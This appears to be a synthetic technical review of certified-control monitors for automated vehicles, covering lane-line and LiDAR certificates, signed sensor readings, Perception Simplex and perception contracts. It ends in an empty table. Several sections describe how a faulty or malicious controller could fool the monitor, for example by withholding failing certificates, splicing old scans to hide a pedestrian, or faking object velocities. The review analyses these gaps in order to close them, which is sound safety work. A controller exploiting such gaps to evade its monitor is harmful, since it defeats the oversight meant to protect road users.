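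The minimum width of a normal line is still 4 inches, although the manual notes that 6-inch lines can help both human drivers and automated systems. Its guidance for agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles, reproduced by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, suggests lines at least 6 inches wide and dotted extensions along all ramps. Agencies only "should consider" these measures, so an automated vehicle can't rely on a road having them. States had until January 2026 to adopt the 2023 manual. A revision came into force on 5 March 2026, but it has no substantive effect, according to FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026). The technical corrections in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* do not change the line widths or the retroreflectivity minimum.

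Agencies must remove old markings that might confuse road users, or make them unidentifiable, "as soon as practicable". This provision would directly help the geometric test, but until agencies act, such markings can still pass both lane-line tests.

A designer could include "the lines meet the federal minimum" among the assumptions that link the specification to the requirement. The rule doesn't guarantee that the lines comply, so somebody would have to measure them on the roads where the cars will drive.

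### How rare wrong rejections have to be

A monitor that checks 20 certificates a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. To stop the car needlessly no more than once in 10,000 hours, it can make at most one wrong rejection in 720 million checks, or about 1.4 in a billion. This assumes that errors are independent and that every rejection stops the car. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would average one needless stop a day.

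The neural-network checker of Xu and colleagues wrongly rejected about 4% of real lane lines, nearly 30 million times the rate acceptable here. Their checker was designed for a different task, but the gap illustrates how far a promising laboratory result can be from a usable monitor.

The target also restricts the choice of tolerance. Suppose the error in the measured average width follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. To reject only 1.4 good lanes in a billion, the designer has to set the limit at about six standard deviations, or 60 cm. On a freeway, the monitor would then accept any pair of lines between roughly 10 and 14 feet apart. Halving the standard deviation would halve the limit, which is a good reason to spend money on better measurement before arguing about thresholds. However, the normal distribution is unreliable that far out, because errors of that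 size come from unusual events, such as a speed bump or a patch of glare, that don't follow the pattern of everyday noise.

Counting wrong rejections directly is more convincing. To show with 95% confidence that needless stops occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without one. This is feasible because the monitor can run on recorded drives, as it did with openpilot. The developer can rerun the same recordings after changing the limits, but should keep some drives aside, since limits tuned to a set of recordings will look better on those recordings than on new roads.

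### Waiting for several rejections

The monitor could also act only after several rejections in a row. If it waits for five, the car stops needlessly only when all five are wrong. If errors are independent, each check could wrongly reject 1.7% of the time and the fleet would still meet the target, because 0.017 to the fifth power is about 1.4 in a billion. The wait takes 0.25 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 7.8 m. The lane monitor took 0.18 seconds per certificate on a laptop, and at that rate the wait would take 0.9 seconds and the car would travel 28 m.

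Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, however, so their errors are far from independent. At 70 mph, a car takes 3.2 seconds to pass a 100 m stretch of faded line. That allows 64 checks, all of which may fail for the same reason. If each wrong rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about two thirds of first rejections lead to five in a row, and the permitted error rate rises only from 1.4 to 2.1 in a billion. Waiting works well against brief disturbances, such as a jolt or a splash on the lens, but hardly helps with worn paint.

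Waiting for five rejections in a row can also miss real errors, such as when a detector repeatedly outputs four wrong pairs of lines and then one right pair. Counting rejections within a window, say five out of the last eight, avoids this. For obstacles, the designer has to add the distance the car travels during the wait to the stopping distance in the LiDAR rules, or the car may not be able to stop in time.

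Jackson and colleagues suggested a more ambitious approach, accumulating evidence over successive certificates to cope with hidden lane lines. The same approach would let a LiDAR certificate contain areas with too few points, as long as the same areas did not stay empty in later scans. This would help distinguish snow from obstacles, because a snowflake leaves a hole in a different place each time, while a fallen branch keeps blocking the same part of the lane. Neither MIT paper develops the idea into a specification, which would have to define how long a reading stays valid and how the monitor corrects for the car's own movement.

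In the project's demonstration of signed camera images, the monitor sent a stop command as soon as a check failed, but if no certificate arrived, it waited 0.8 seconds before stopping the car. At 70 mph, the car travels 25 m in that time. A controller can therefore avoid an immediate stop by withholding a certificate that it predicts will fail. A production monitor should treat a missing certificate like a rejected one, apart from a small allowance for transmission delays.

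### Braking as the default response

In 2019, Jackson and colleagues chose braking as the default response to a failed check because they took the failure to mean that the car is "driving blind". The controller has the full sensor data and the best algorithms available, so if it can't produce evidence that its action is safe, it is probably broken. Other critical systems also shut down when an internal check fails.

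Jackson and colleagues mention an awkward example of that practice in a footnote. The immediate cause of the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket was a calculation error that made the inertial guidance system shut down. They note that nobody can be sure whether the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored the error.

How strongly a rejection indicates a controller failure depends on the tolerances. Suppose a controller loses the lane once in 100 hours, while faded or hidden lines cause one wrong rejection an hour. Then only about one rejection in a hundred means that the controller has lost the lane. The worn paint and queuing cars that led to rejections in the openpilot trial, for instance, were not controller faults. It becomes reasonable to infer a failure from a rejection once wrong rejections are much rarer than real failures, and the published tests don't come close to showing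 that they are.

Braking can itself cause a crash. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a truck coming up fast from behind, and elsewhere the project's papers call emergency braking on an empty highway "clearly unacceptable". As a rough calculation, if two vehicles are travelling at 70 mph, the one in front brakes at 5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 47 m to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², a gap of about 4 m is enough, because the follower can still brake at 5 m/s².

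### Alternatives to immediate braking

Handing control to a human driver avoids the sudden stop but requires an attentive driver, and a robotaxi may not have a driver. People who supervise an automatic system for long periods become less alert, which is why Jackson and colleagues consider even a handover problematic. If a driver needs five seconds to take over at 70 mph, the car travels 156 m in that time.

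The monitor could instead rely on the last certificates it accepted. Old evidence runs out as the car uses up the road that it covers. If the last accepted certificate established a clear distance *R*, the car can continue at speed *v* for a time

*t* = (*R* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

before it has to brake at rate *a*. In the highway example with a clear distance of 100 m, a car at 20 m/s could wait 3 seconds. If the certificate covered only the stopping distance of 40 m, the car couldn't wait at all.

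Reusing old detections is safer for lane lines, which don't move, than for obstacles, since a pedestrian can step into a lane that was clear three seconds ago. To reuse old lines, the monitor needs a trusted record of how far the car has moved and turned. A heading error of 1° misplaces a line 20 m ahead by 35 cm.

Braking in response to a rejected lane also depends on lane lines detected earlier, which the 2019 argument omits. From 70 mph, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes over six seconds and about 98 m to stop, and it has to steer throughout. If it drives straight in a bend of 500 m radius, it starts to leave its lane after about 30 m. The lines it follows while stopping must therefore come from a certificate that passed and reach 98 m ahead. At that distance, half a degree of pitch error makes a 3.66 m lane look 2.1 m wide, so the response to rejection makes accurate pitch data even more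 important.

Jackson and colleagues also suggested giving the monitor some direct access to the sensors, only to check that braking is safe. But the monitor would then have to interpret the traffic behind the car. To avoid this, the controller could also supply certificates for the road behind, using the same kind of LiDAR rules as for the road ahead. The monitor would keep the latest rear certificate that passed and brake hard only if it showed a large enough gap. It would also need a rule for when there isn't good evidence that either continuing or braking hard is safe.

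How hard the car brakes can depend on which certificate failed. When the LiDAR certificate fails, something may be in the way, and hard braking is usually the lesser risk. When only the lane lines fail and the road ahead is still demonstrably clear, the car can follow the last accepted lines and slow down gently, then brake harder before those lines run out. At 2 m/s², it loses about 4 mph in the first second, so a brief lapse barely slows the car.

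## Checking that the evidence is real, fresh and on the road

Lane lines can pass both the geometric and the conformance test without being on the road. A dashcam video shows a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, almost hitting a concrete barrier. Its software had presumably mistaken a band of sunlight along the barrier for a lane line. Jackson and colleagues checked one image from the video and confirmed that the resulting lane lines would fail the geometric test. They believe their tests would catch most errors of this kind, but accept that other false lines on a barrier might pass.

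One image is thin support for that belief, and the geometry gives some reason to doubt it. The bird's-eye view treats everything in the image as if it lay on the road. If the camera is at height *H*, a stripe at height *h* on a barrier *y* metres to the side appears at a sideways distance of

*y*′ = *y* × *H* / (*H* − *h*)

The distance ahead does not appear in this formula. A level stripe on a barrier that runs parallel to the lane therefore always looks parallel to the lane markings, and only the width condition can reject it. Suppose the camera is 1.2 m above the road and the stripe is 60 cm up, so the stripe appears twice as far to the side as it is. If the camera is 1.83 m from a real left marking and 0.92 m from the barrier, the lane appears to be almost exactly 3.66 m wide, with the car in the middle. A car 1.9 m wide would already be scraping the barrier. The conformance test would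 not reject the stripe either, because the image does contain a thin bright line there.

### Requiring the lines to lie on the ground

The MIT project's remedy was a certificate that combines camera and LiDAR data. The controller submits the image, the proposed lines, LiDAR points that lie on those lines, and a ground plane (a flat surface representing the road). The monitor checks that the points correspond to the lines and are close to the plane. A stripe 60 cm up a barrier fails the second check.

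To select the points, the controller must match each pixel to a laser reading. Most pixels fall between two scan rows, and the nearest reading may be well away from the line, which matters most when a barrier stands right beside it. Richmond's controller therefore uses only the few points where a lane line crosses a scan row. If the racecar's scanner were mounted 1.8 m above the road on a full-sized car, eight of its sixteen rows would point downwards. On a flat road, they would reach the ground about 7, 8, 9, 11, 15, 21, 34 and 103 m ahead, so the monitor would have no evidence about the height of a line between 34 and 103 m ahead.

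Richmond also treated the camera and the scanner as if they were in the same place. This is a fair approximation on a small racecar, but it would fail on a car with the camera 1.2 m and the scanner 1.8 m above the road. If the camera sees a marking 10 m ahead and 1.83 m to the side, a laser beam sent in the same direction from the scanner reaches the road 15 m ahead and 2.75 m to the side. If there were a barrier just outside the lane, the beam would hit it and the monitor would reject a genuine line. A full-sized car would need to allow for the actual mounting positions, and engineers would have to include those measurements in the trusted base.

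### Proving where the ground is

The ground check is reliable only if the ground plane is accurate. Richmond's controller finds the plane with an algorithm called RANSAC (random sample consensus), which picks three LiDAR points at random, calculates the plane through them and counts how many other points lie within 10 cm of it. The controller considers only planes that are low and level enough to be the ground, because the largest flat surface in a scan may be a wall. It repeats the process until it has tried 20 such planes, then keeps the one with the most points.

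The monitor cannot easily repeat the search, because the algorithm is hard to verify and the monitor receives only the points in the certificate. Richmond's solution was a certificate within the certificate, or subcertificate, that supports the controller's choice of plane. The monitor accepts the plane if:

- it is nearly level and low enough (one example allows a tilt of up to about 14° and any height below the scanner);
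- a required number of points from the scanner's lowest row lie on it;
- a dense patch of points, about half a metre square in Richmond's tests, also lies on it.

The lowest row normally hits the road close to the car. Its points form roughly a line across the road, so a plane through them can still tilt forwards or backwards. The patch, which can be anywhere else on the road, determines that tilt.

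Richmond points out that a false plane could pass if a truck ahead carried a billboard at just the right slant, but considers this unlikely to last more than a moment. A production monitor could also reject a plane that differs sharply from the previous ones, although it would have to store them.

A controller could cheat more easily by using the barrier itself, because the rules do not specify which part of the lowest row the points must come from. A plane through the real left marking and the stripe on the barrier, 2.75 m away and 60 cm up, tilts sideways by about 12°, within the example limit. The road is less than 10 cm from this plane anywhere within 47 cm of the left marking. If the monitor used a tolerance of 10 cm, a controller could take both the low points and the patch from that strip, and both lines would appear to lie on the ground. Richmond expects that a false plane would have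 to contain most of the lowest row, but that is true only if the required number of points is high enough.

Engineers could close this gap by requiring the low points to extend across the whole lane, with a limit on the space between them as in the LiDAR density rule. They could also set a much lower limit on tilt. The monitor measures tilt relative to the car, which leans with the road, so a real road surface should rarely appear to tilt by more than a few degrees. With a limit of 3°, a plane that starts at the left marking would be at most 14 cm above the road at the barrier.

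### The raised-tape test

To imitate the barrier, the researchers laid one strip of tape on the floor and fixed the other to a table and the backs of some laptops. In the racecar's camera image, the two strips looked like a normal lane. The monitor rejected the certificate because the LiDAR points on the raised strip were not on the ground plane.

That test did not yet use the subcertificate, so the monitor accepted the controller's plane without checking it. Richmond tested the subcertificate separately on a single recorded scan. The monitor accepted a valid subcertificate and rejected two faulty ones, one with low points off the plane and one with too few low points. Richmond did not test a faulty patch, and the monitor checked the patch's density only horizontally. In their 2021 paper, Jackson and colleagues still count the plane-finding algorithm as part of the trusted base and describe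 a certificate for it as future work.

The controller sometimes took more than 20 seconds to produce a subcertificate, while the monitor took about a millisecond to check a valid one. A car at 70 mph travels over 600 m in 20 seconds. The controller would not have to start from scratch in every cycle, as Richmond notes, but it would still need a faster search.

Hills are a more basic problem, because one flat plane cannot represent a curved road. In a dip with a radius of 3 km, the road 34 m ahead is 19 cm above a plane that touches the road at the car, so a monitor with a 10 cm tolerance would reject genuine markings. Richmond calls this a severe limitation and asks what the detector adds on flat roads, where engineers could calculate a fixed plane from the scanner's mounting height and current angle.

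On such roads the fixed plane seems the better choice, since it needs neither the search nor the subcertificate. But it needs an accurate measurement of the car's pitch, because an error of half a degree moves the plane by 30 cm at a distance of 34 m.

Guajardo and colleagues later used a simpler rule of this kind. Their controller labels some groups of LiDAR points as ground, and the monitor checks that every point in those groups is at ground level. The monitor therefore rejects a certificate that labels an obstacle as road. They admit that their checks do not allow for sensor noise, so one bad reading could cause a good certificate to fail.

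### Signing the readings

All of these checks rely on signatures to show that the controller has not altered the readings. A bug could cause it to alter them, as could an intruder if the controller is connected to the internet.

The simplest scheme that Richmond tested uses a secret number known only to the scanner and the monitor. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. For each LiDAR point, the scanner calculates

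code = hash(point, time, secret)

and sends the code along with the point and the time. The monitor repeats the calculation and compares the results. A controller that alters the point or the time cannot produce the matching code, because it does not know the secret.

The other schemes use a pair of keys. The scanner signs readings with a private key, and the monitor checks the signatures with a public key that cannot create them. If someone reads the monitor's memory, this is safer than Richmond's shared secret, which would let them forge readings. Richmond's design also builds the secret into the hardware at the factory, so it would be hard to replace after a theft.

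Richmond timed four schemes on a 2017 laptop. The last column scales up the signing times to a full scan of 25,000 points.

| Scheme | Sign 100 points | Sign and verify 100 points | Sign a full scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with shared secret | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.16 s |
| Ed25519 | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms | 1.4 s |
| RSA | 502 ms | 506 ms | 125 s |
| DSS | 297 ms | 806 ms | 74 s |

The scanner completes a scan every 50 ms, and an average certificate contains about 70 points. Richmond concluded that the shared-secret hash and Ed25519 were both fast enough. Jackson and colleagues preferred the hash and were less sure about Ed25519.

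This comparison is fair for the monitor, which verifies only the points in the certificate. But the scanner has no information about which points the controller will select, so it has to sign all of them. On the laptop, hashing alone would take about three times as long as the scan. A dedicated chip would be much faster, but it makes more sense to reduce the number of signatures.

A hash tree would do this. The scanner hashes each point, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs it. The controller then sends each selected point with the roughly 15 hashes that connect it to the signed hash. With 32-byte hashes, this adds about 34 KB to a 70-point certificate, more than ten times its original size but still less than a camera image.

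### Keeping old readings out

A signature remains valid after the scene has changed, so a controller could submit an old scan of an empty road. The monitor can prevent this by checking the time in each signature and rejecting readings that are too old. This requires the sensor and the monitor to have synchronised clocks, which become part of the trusted base.

A fairly generous age limit is risky for LiDAR because a controller can combine points from different scans. Richmond suggests such a limit because a car's surroundings do not usually change very quickly, but a pedestrian who crosses the road at 1.4 m/s moves 1.1 m in 0.8 seconds, about twice the width of their body. Every direction that the pedestrian blocks now was therefore open 0.8 seconds ago. If a controller used the older scan for those directions and the latest scan for the rest, the pedestrian would disappear, although every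 point would be genuine and recent. The monitor should therefore require all the points in a certificate to come from the same scan, and accept only scans that are at most a few tenths of a second old.

In the project's demonstration, a program that stood in for the sensor picked dashcam images at random, then time-stamped and signed them. The controller found the lane lines and sent a certificate to the monitor, which signaled the actuators to continue or stop. Jackson and colleagues wrote four faulty controllers, and the monitor caught all of them.

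| What the faulty controller did | Check that applies |
|---|---|
| Proposed wrong lane lines | Geometric and conformance tests |
| Changed the image or its timestamp | Signature |
| Sent old images | The image must be newer than any the monitor has received, and at most 0.8 seconds old |
| Sent nothing | The monitor stops the car after 0.8 seconds without a certificate |

The two time limits add together. The monitor can accept an image that is already 0.8 seconds old and then wait another 0.8 seconds for the next certificate. By then the car is acting on an image 1.6 seconds old, and at 70 mph it has travelled 50 m since the image was taken. Designers should set a single limit on how old the evidence can be when the car acts on it.

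Signatures also do not protect the monitor. An intruder who controls the main software could try to change the monitor's code or send commands straight to the brakes. The researchers therefore ran the sensor, controller, monitor and actuator programs in separate Docker containers, which are isolated environments on one computer, and set up a separate network for each permitted connection. They chose containers over virtual machines or separate hardware for speed and portability. But containers share the computer's operating-system kernel, so the kernel must be part of the trusted base. In a real car, a separate processor with its own connection to the brakes would be easier to defend.

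Jackson and colleagues also suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. The certificate would then contain only coordinates specifying where to look, and the monitor would take those readings itself. The controller would no longer supply readings that it could forge or replay, and the monitor would still not have to interpret the scene. But the controller would still choose where the monitor looks.

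### Genuine readings that mislead

A valid signature cannot show that the sensor measured the world correctly. Richmond's design explicitly excludes physical interference, such as reflective surfaces placed on the road.

Much of the research on attacking self-driving cars concerns interference of this kind. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and finds that 41 involve manipulating what goes into the sensors. If the interference happens before the sensor signs its reading, the signature will still be valid. Most of the studies tested their attacks only in simulation or on recorded data, so the count is a poor guide to the danger on real roads.

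*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of 121 papers, stresses the practical obstacles. Distance and viewing angle limit attempts to deceive a LiDAR, and newer scanners have built-in defences. An error must also get through the rest of the driving software before it affects the car. This last point applies to certified control too, because the monitor only checks what the controller proposes. A controller that detects the deception by comparing its sensors can still brake. Otherwise, the monitor has only the same false readings to rely on.

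Readings can also mislead without any tampering, as with the trailer of pipes that Jackson and colleagues described in 2019. Their suggestion of requiring more points may not be enough. The touching walls of two neighbouring pipes might be 3 cm thick together. At 40 m, the racecar's scanner leaves at least 7 cm between neighbouring readings, so any limit on horizontal spacing that it can meet is wide enough for the walls to fit between two readings. The controller picks a beam through the opening on either side. The scanner would detect a real trailer mainly from its solid parts, such as its frame and wheels, and from the pipes that do not point at the scanner. At 40 m, a beam can pass through a pipe 12 m long and 30 cm wide only if the pipe is within about a metre of the scanner's centre line.

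The monitor could request readings from random directions, so that the controller could not pick only the favourable ones. If the trailer blocked 15% of the directions, 20 random readings would include at least one short reading 96% of the time. But a snowfall that reflected 15% of the beams would give the same result on an empty road, so the monitor would again need a way to tell snow from an obstacle.

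Jackson and colleagues concede that certified control makes the problem somewhat worse, because a malicious controller could look for chances to build such certificates, but they expect such an attack to have limited effect. An ordinary bug seems a more likely cause than an attack. For example, a snow filter that removes points with few neighbours could mistakenly delete the edges of the pipes, which return only a few scattered points at close range.

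## Writing the criteria for detected objects

The LiDAR rules for a clear path treat everything ahead as stationary, so a monitor that enforced them would brake whenever the car followed another vehicle at a normal distance. To allow following, the monitor must accept that some readings come from a vehicle that is moving away. The certificate must therefore include claims about objects and their speeds, and the acceptance specification must include tests for those claims.

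Guajardo and colleagues presented such a specification at a workshop in May 2021. They designed it to address three perception errors: the controller misses an object, merges several objects into one (such as a pedestrian and a parked car), or confuses the road surface with an obstacle.

The controller can use both cameras and LiDAR to divide the scene into objects. The certificate contains only LiDAR points, because each one has a direct physical meaning. It has four parts:

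- sets of points, one for each object;
- for each set, a list of pairs of points;
- for each set, a velocity;
- labels that mark which sets belong to the road or another ground surface, such as the pavement.

Each point comes with its own position and velocity relative to the car. The monitor applies five tests.

| Test | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Spatial contiguity | The two points in each listed pair are no more than a fixed distance apart |
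| Consistent velocity | The points in each listed pair have velocities close to the velocity of their set |
| Sufficient density | Each cell of a grid across the view ahead contains at least one point from some set |
| Ground height | Each point in a set labelled as ground is at ground level |
| Collision distance | No point in a set is within the relative stopping distance for that set |

The first two tests detect merged objects, the third rules out holes in the interpretation, and the fourth prevents the controller from labeling an obstacle as road. The fifth uses the objects to prevent a collision.

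The list of pairs saves the monitor a search. To confirm that 200 points form one connected object, it needs only 199 pairs that link them all. But the published test does not require the pairs to link all the points, so a controller could merge a pedestrian with a car and list only pairs within one or the other. The monitor should therefore also check that each new pair joins one more point to those already linked, and that no point is left over.

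The distance limit is hard to set. At 40 m, the rows of the racecar's scanner are 1.4 m apart, so a smaller limit would split a car into several objects, but a larger one would let a pedestrian 1.4 m away count as part of the car. Guajardo and colleagues also note that readings from a single surface can be farther apart than the limit if the beams strike it at a shallow angle. For example, on the side of a long truck 2 m to the left of the scanner, readings 0.2° apart are about 3 m apart at a distance of 40 m.

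### Checking the speed claims

The relative stopping distance is the car's own stopping distance minus the distance that the object ahead will cover while it brakes. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop behind a stationary truck. If the truck is moving at 15 m/s and brakes equally hard, it covers 22.5 m before stopping, so a gap of 17.5 m is enough to pass. A controller that wrongly reports a stationary truck as moving at 15 m/s can therefore pass with less than half the gap it needs.

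The velocity test should prevent this, but the published version compares points in pairs, so it cannot check a set with only one point. A controller could put each point on the truck into its own set and assign each set any velocity. Guajardo and colleagues say that their tests cannot detect a single object split into several, but they do not mention this consequence for velocity.

Comparing each point's velocity with that of its set would fix the flaw. Splitting an object would then no longer affect the collision test, because each piece would still have to be far enough away for its measured speed. The monitor could even calculate the stopping distance from each point's own velocity and ignore the grouping. The grouping would matter more if the monitor used an object's type to predict its path, which the 2021 version did not do.

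All of this depends on a sensor that can sign a velocity for each point. The racecar's scanner measures only distance. Some LiDARs also measure speed, but only along the beam, so they detect the motion of a car pulling away but not of a cyclist crossing at right angles. The 2021 tests ran in the CARLA simulator, where the true velocity of every object is available. Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a system that cannot determine velocities reliably must assume a conservatively high speed for the obstacle. For a car in front, the cautious assumption is that it is stationary, which brings back the needless braking that the speed claims were meant to avoid.

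The collision test also needs to specify which objects are in the way. As written, it applies to every set of points, including the road and the cars parked beside it. At 20 m/s, any parked car less than 40 m away would fail the test. A usable version has to exempt the ground and limit the test to the autonomous car's path, so it needs lane lines or other evidence of where that car is going.

### The bicycle crossing and three other scenarios

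Guajardo and colleagues tried four scenarios in CARLA. The car followed another car, approached a stationary car, met a bicycle crossing the road, and drove behind a lead car that had two more vehicles ahead of it, which were so close together that the controller did not distinguish them. The bicycle scenario was based on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road.

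The paper describes the result only for the bicycle. The controller had divided the scene correctly, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so the certificate failed the collision test and the monitor would have triggered emergency braking.

The simulation reproduces the layout of the Tempe crash but not its cause. In Tempe, the car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and failed to respond in time, whereas in the simulation the perception was right and only the proposed action was wrong. A closer imitation would have left the bicycle out of the certificate to see whether the density test detected the omission. Like the LiDAR rules for a clear path, the five tests do not depend on what the object is, so an unstable classification is no reason to leave an object out of the certificate.

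The paper gives no error rates for any scenario. It concludes that the simulations "suggest that the approach is practical", and they cannot support a stronger claim.

### Running a simple detector beside the learned one

*Perception Simplex* describes a monitor with its own simple perception program, an approach that Jackson and colleagues rejected. It adapts Simplex, an older design in which a simple, reliable controller takes over from a more capable one when necessary. Baidu's Apollo 5.0 software drives the car, while the monitor uses Depth Clustering, the LiDAR algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analysed, to detect obstacles.

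Depth Clustering works upwards through each column of LiDAR points, starting with the lowest beam, which must hit the road. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. If the slope changes by more than 10° at a point, the algorithm treats that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

A short argument shows that an upright obstacle cannot escape if two neighbouring beams hit it:

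1. The slope between the two points on the obstacle is 90°.
2. Let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the lower of the two. The slope then changes first by α and next by 90° − α.
3. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on α. Suppose the last point on the road is 2 m in front of the obstacle. A beam that hits the obstacle 40 cm above the road gives a slope of 11°, which is enough, but one that hits it at 30 cm gives only 8.5°. The same calculation, using the beam angles and the scanner's height, gives the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance.

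The monitor then compares its obstacles with Apollo's. If it finds one that the car might hit and that Apollo has not listed, it brakes. If Apollo has listed the obstacle, the monitor does nothing, even if Apollo then drives into it. The paper gives the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting it may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse. The monitor therefore checks whether Apollo has detected the obstacle, unlike the collision test of Guajardo and colleagues, which checks whether the car can stop in time.

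For stationary obstacles of a given minimum height, the car is certain to stop in time if its speed stays below

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

where *a* is the deceleration, *L* is the delay before the brakes respond and *D* is the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 75 cm high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the paper gets 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 m, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m.

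The assumed delay is too short for a guarantee, which has to use the worst case, though the correction is modest. In the paper's measurements, the detector took up to 38 ms and the comparison up to 10 ms, which lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. Including the wait for the next scan, at ten scans a second, lowers it further to about 16.7 m/s.

Bad weather matters more. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth of its normal value, which would reduce the limit to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth, or 1 m. In the simulation, the lowest beam first reaches the road at 3.9 m, so there is no guarantee at any speed in dense fog.

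### How well the simple detector performed

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues tested the Depth Clustering algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% and covered at least 75% of its width. They allowed underestimates of distance because these lead only to unnecessary braking. The test included 7,565 obstacles after they removed those that were too close to the scanner or posed no risk of collision.

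An automatic comparison found that 7,402 of 7,565 vehicle instances were detected and 163 were apparently missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to boxes in the dataset that were too large or in the wrong place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. The result is encouraging, but the total counts each vehicle once per frame, so the 16 scenes contain far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

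*Perception Simplex* reports 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and distances of 10 to 100 m. In a third of them, the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output. Below the speed limit, the monitored car's results in these runs matched those of a car that braked from the start, but above it, the monitored car had more collisions.

The monitor's main weakness is braking for obstacles that are not in the way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this in CARLA with TransFuser++, a learned driving system. They placed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane and made TransFuser++ behave as if it had not seen the obstacle. With the original monitor, the car completed its route in 1 of 10 runs. In the other nine, it braked to a stop, which ended the run.

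They then let the monitor use the learned system's lane lines. It still braked for obstacles in the car's own lane but only released the throttle for those in the next lane. The car now completed 7 of 10 runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both versions of the monitor stopped the car in time in all 10 runs, while TransFuser++ without the monitor crashed in all 10.

Bansal and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a monitor can safely use learned lane lines, even though this seems to defeat its purpose, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. If the learned system misses an obstacle but gets the lane right, the car still brakes. If it gets the lane wrong, the car is in danger with or without the monitor, so they conclude that using learned lane lines adds no new kind of failure.

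But the new monitor adds a risk when the learned system makes two errors at once. Suppose the system misses a stalled truck and also draws the lane lines so that the truck appears to be in the next lane. The original monitor brakes, and the new one only releases the throttle. The paper's formulas show this increase in risk, which it accepts in exchange for fewer needless stops. The two errors could easily occur together, since both outputs come from the same network and low sun could affect both. A safer version would use the lane lines to discount an obstacle only if they had passed the geometric and conformance tests.

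The guarantee still covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Crossing traffic remains an open problem, according to the 2026 paper. The guarantee therefore would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe, although the monitor might well have braked.

### Bounding the error with perception contracts

A learned detector may see the car ahead and still misjudge its distance. Perception contracts, developed by Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois, address errors of this kind. A contract *M* gives, for each true state *x* of the car and its surroundings, the set *M*(*x*) of estimates that the perception software may output. It has to meet two conditions:

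*h*(*x*, *e*) ∈ *M*(*x*)

*f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) ∈ *R* for every *y* in *M*(*x*)

Here *h* is the perception software, *e* stands for conditions such as fog, *g* is the control software, *f* gives the next state, and *R* is a set of safe states that the car must not leave. The upper condition, conformance, requires the perception software's errors to stay within the contract. The lower condition, correctness, requires the control software to keep the car safe despite any error the contract allows. The permitted error therefore depends on what the control software can tolerate.

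Researchers first applied contracts to keeping a car in a straight lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended them to landing an aircraft and flying a drone through gates. The analysis can reveal conditions that might break a contract, such as a low sun.

A contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road does not have. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore reversed the contract, so that it starts from the estimate and gives the possible true states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses this inverse to correct estimates while the car is driving. Suppose the estimated distance to the car ahead can be wrong by up to 5 m. An estimate of 30 m then fits any true distance from 25 to 35 m. The correction selects the riskiest of these, 25 m, and passes it to the control software.

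Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions: the true state is among the candidates, the control software is safe when its information is perfect, and any response that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for braking, because braking hard enough for a gap of 25 m is also enough for 30 m. It fails for steering. A car 1 m left of the lane's centre and a car 1 m right of it are equally close to an edge, but the steering that keeps one in the lane can drive the other out of it. Miao and colleagues chose their risk formula by trial and error and do not prove that it meets this assumption.

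The correction was tested in CARLA on a system that uses the neural networks YOLO and LaneNet to follow a car and keep to its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect information, but in only 9 with the neural networks, all in clear weather. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 (73%), and those 33 runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect information.

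Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true state was not among the candidates. The steering method seems to have mattered too, because nine of the failures occurred with one method, three with another and none with the third.

The candidates came from another neural network, trained on about 4,000 examples. The safety argument depends on that network. In scenarios outside its training data, its candidates included the true state 91.2% of the time. At 20 estimates a second, they would miss the true state almost twice a second. Earlier contracts used simple formulas or decision trees, which would suit a small monitor better. The monitor could then accept a proposed speed only if it was safe for every distance that fitted the estimate.

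*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) models how often a detector fails, using ranges of probabilities, instead of requiring every error to stay within a fixed bound. It proves that the model is very likely to be conservative, then uses it to calculate a minimum probability that automatic braking will avoid a collision. The paper tests this method in CARLA with YOLO11. The result describes the whole braking system in advance, so it cannot be used to check a single action.

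| | Guajardo and colleagues | *Perception Simplex* | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
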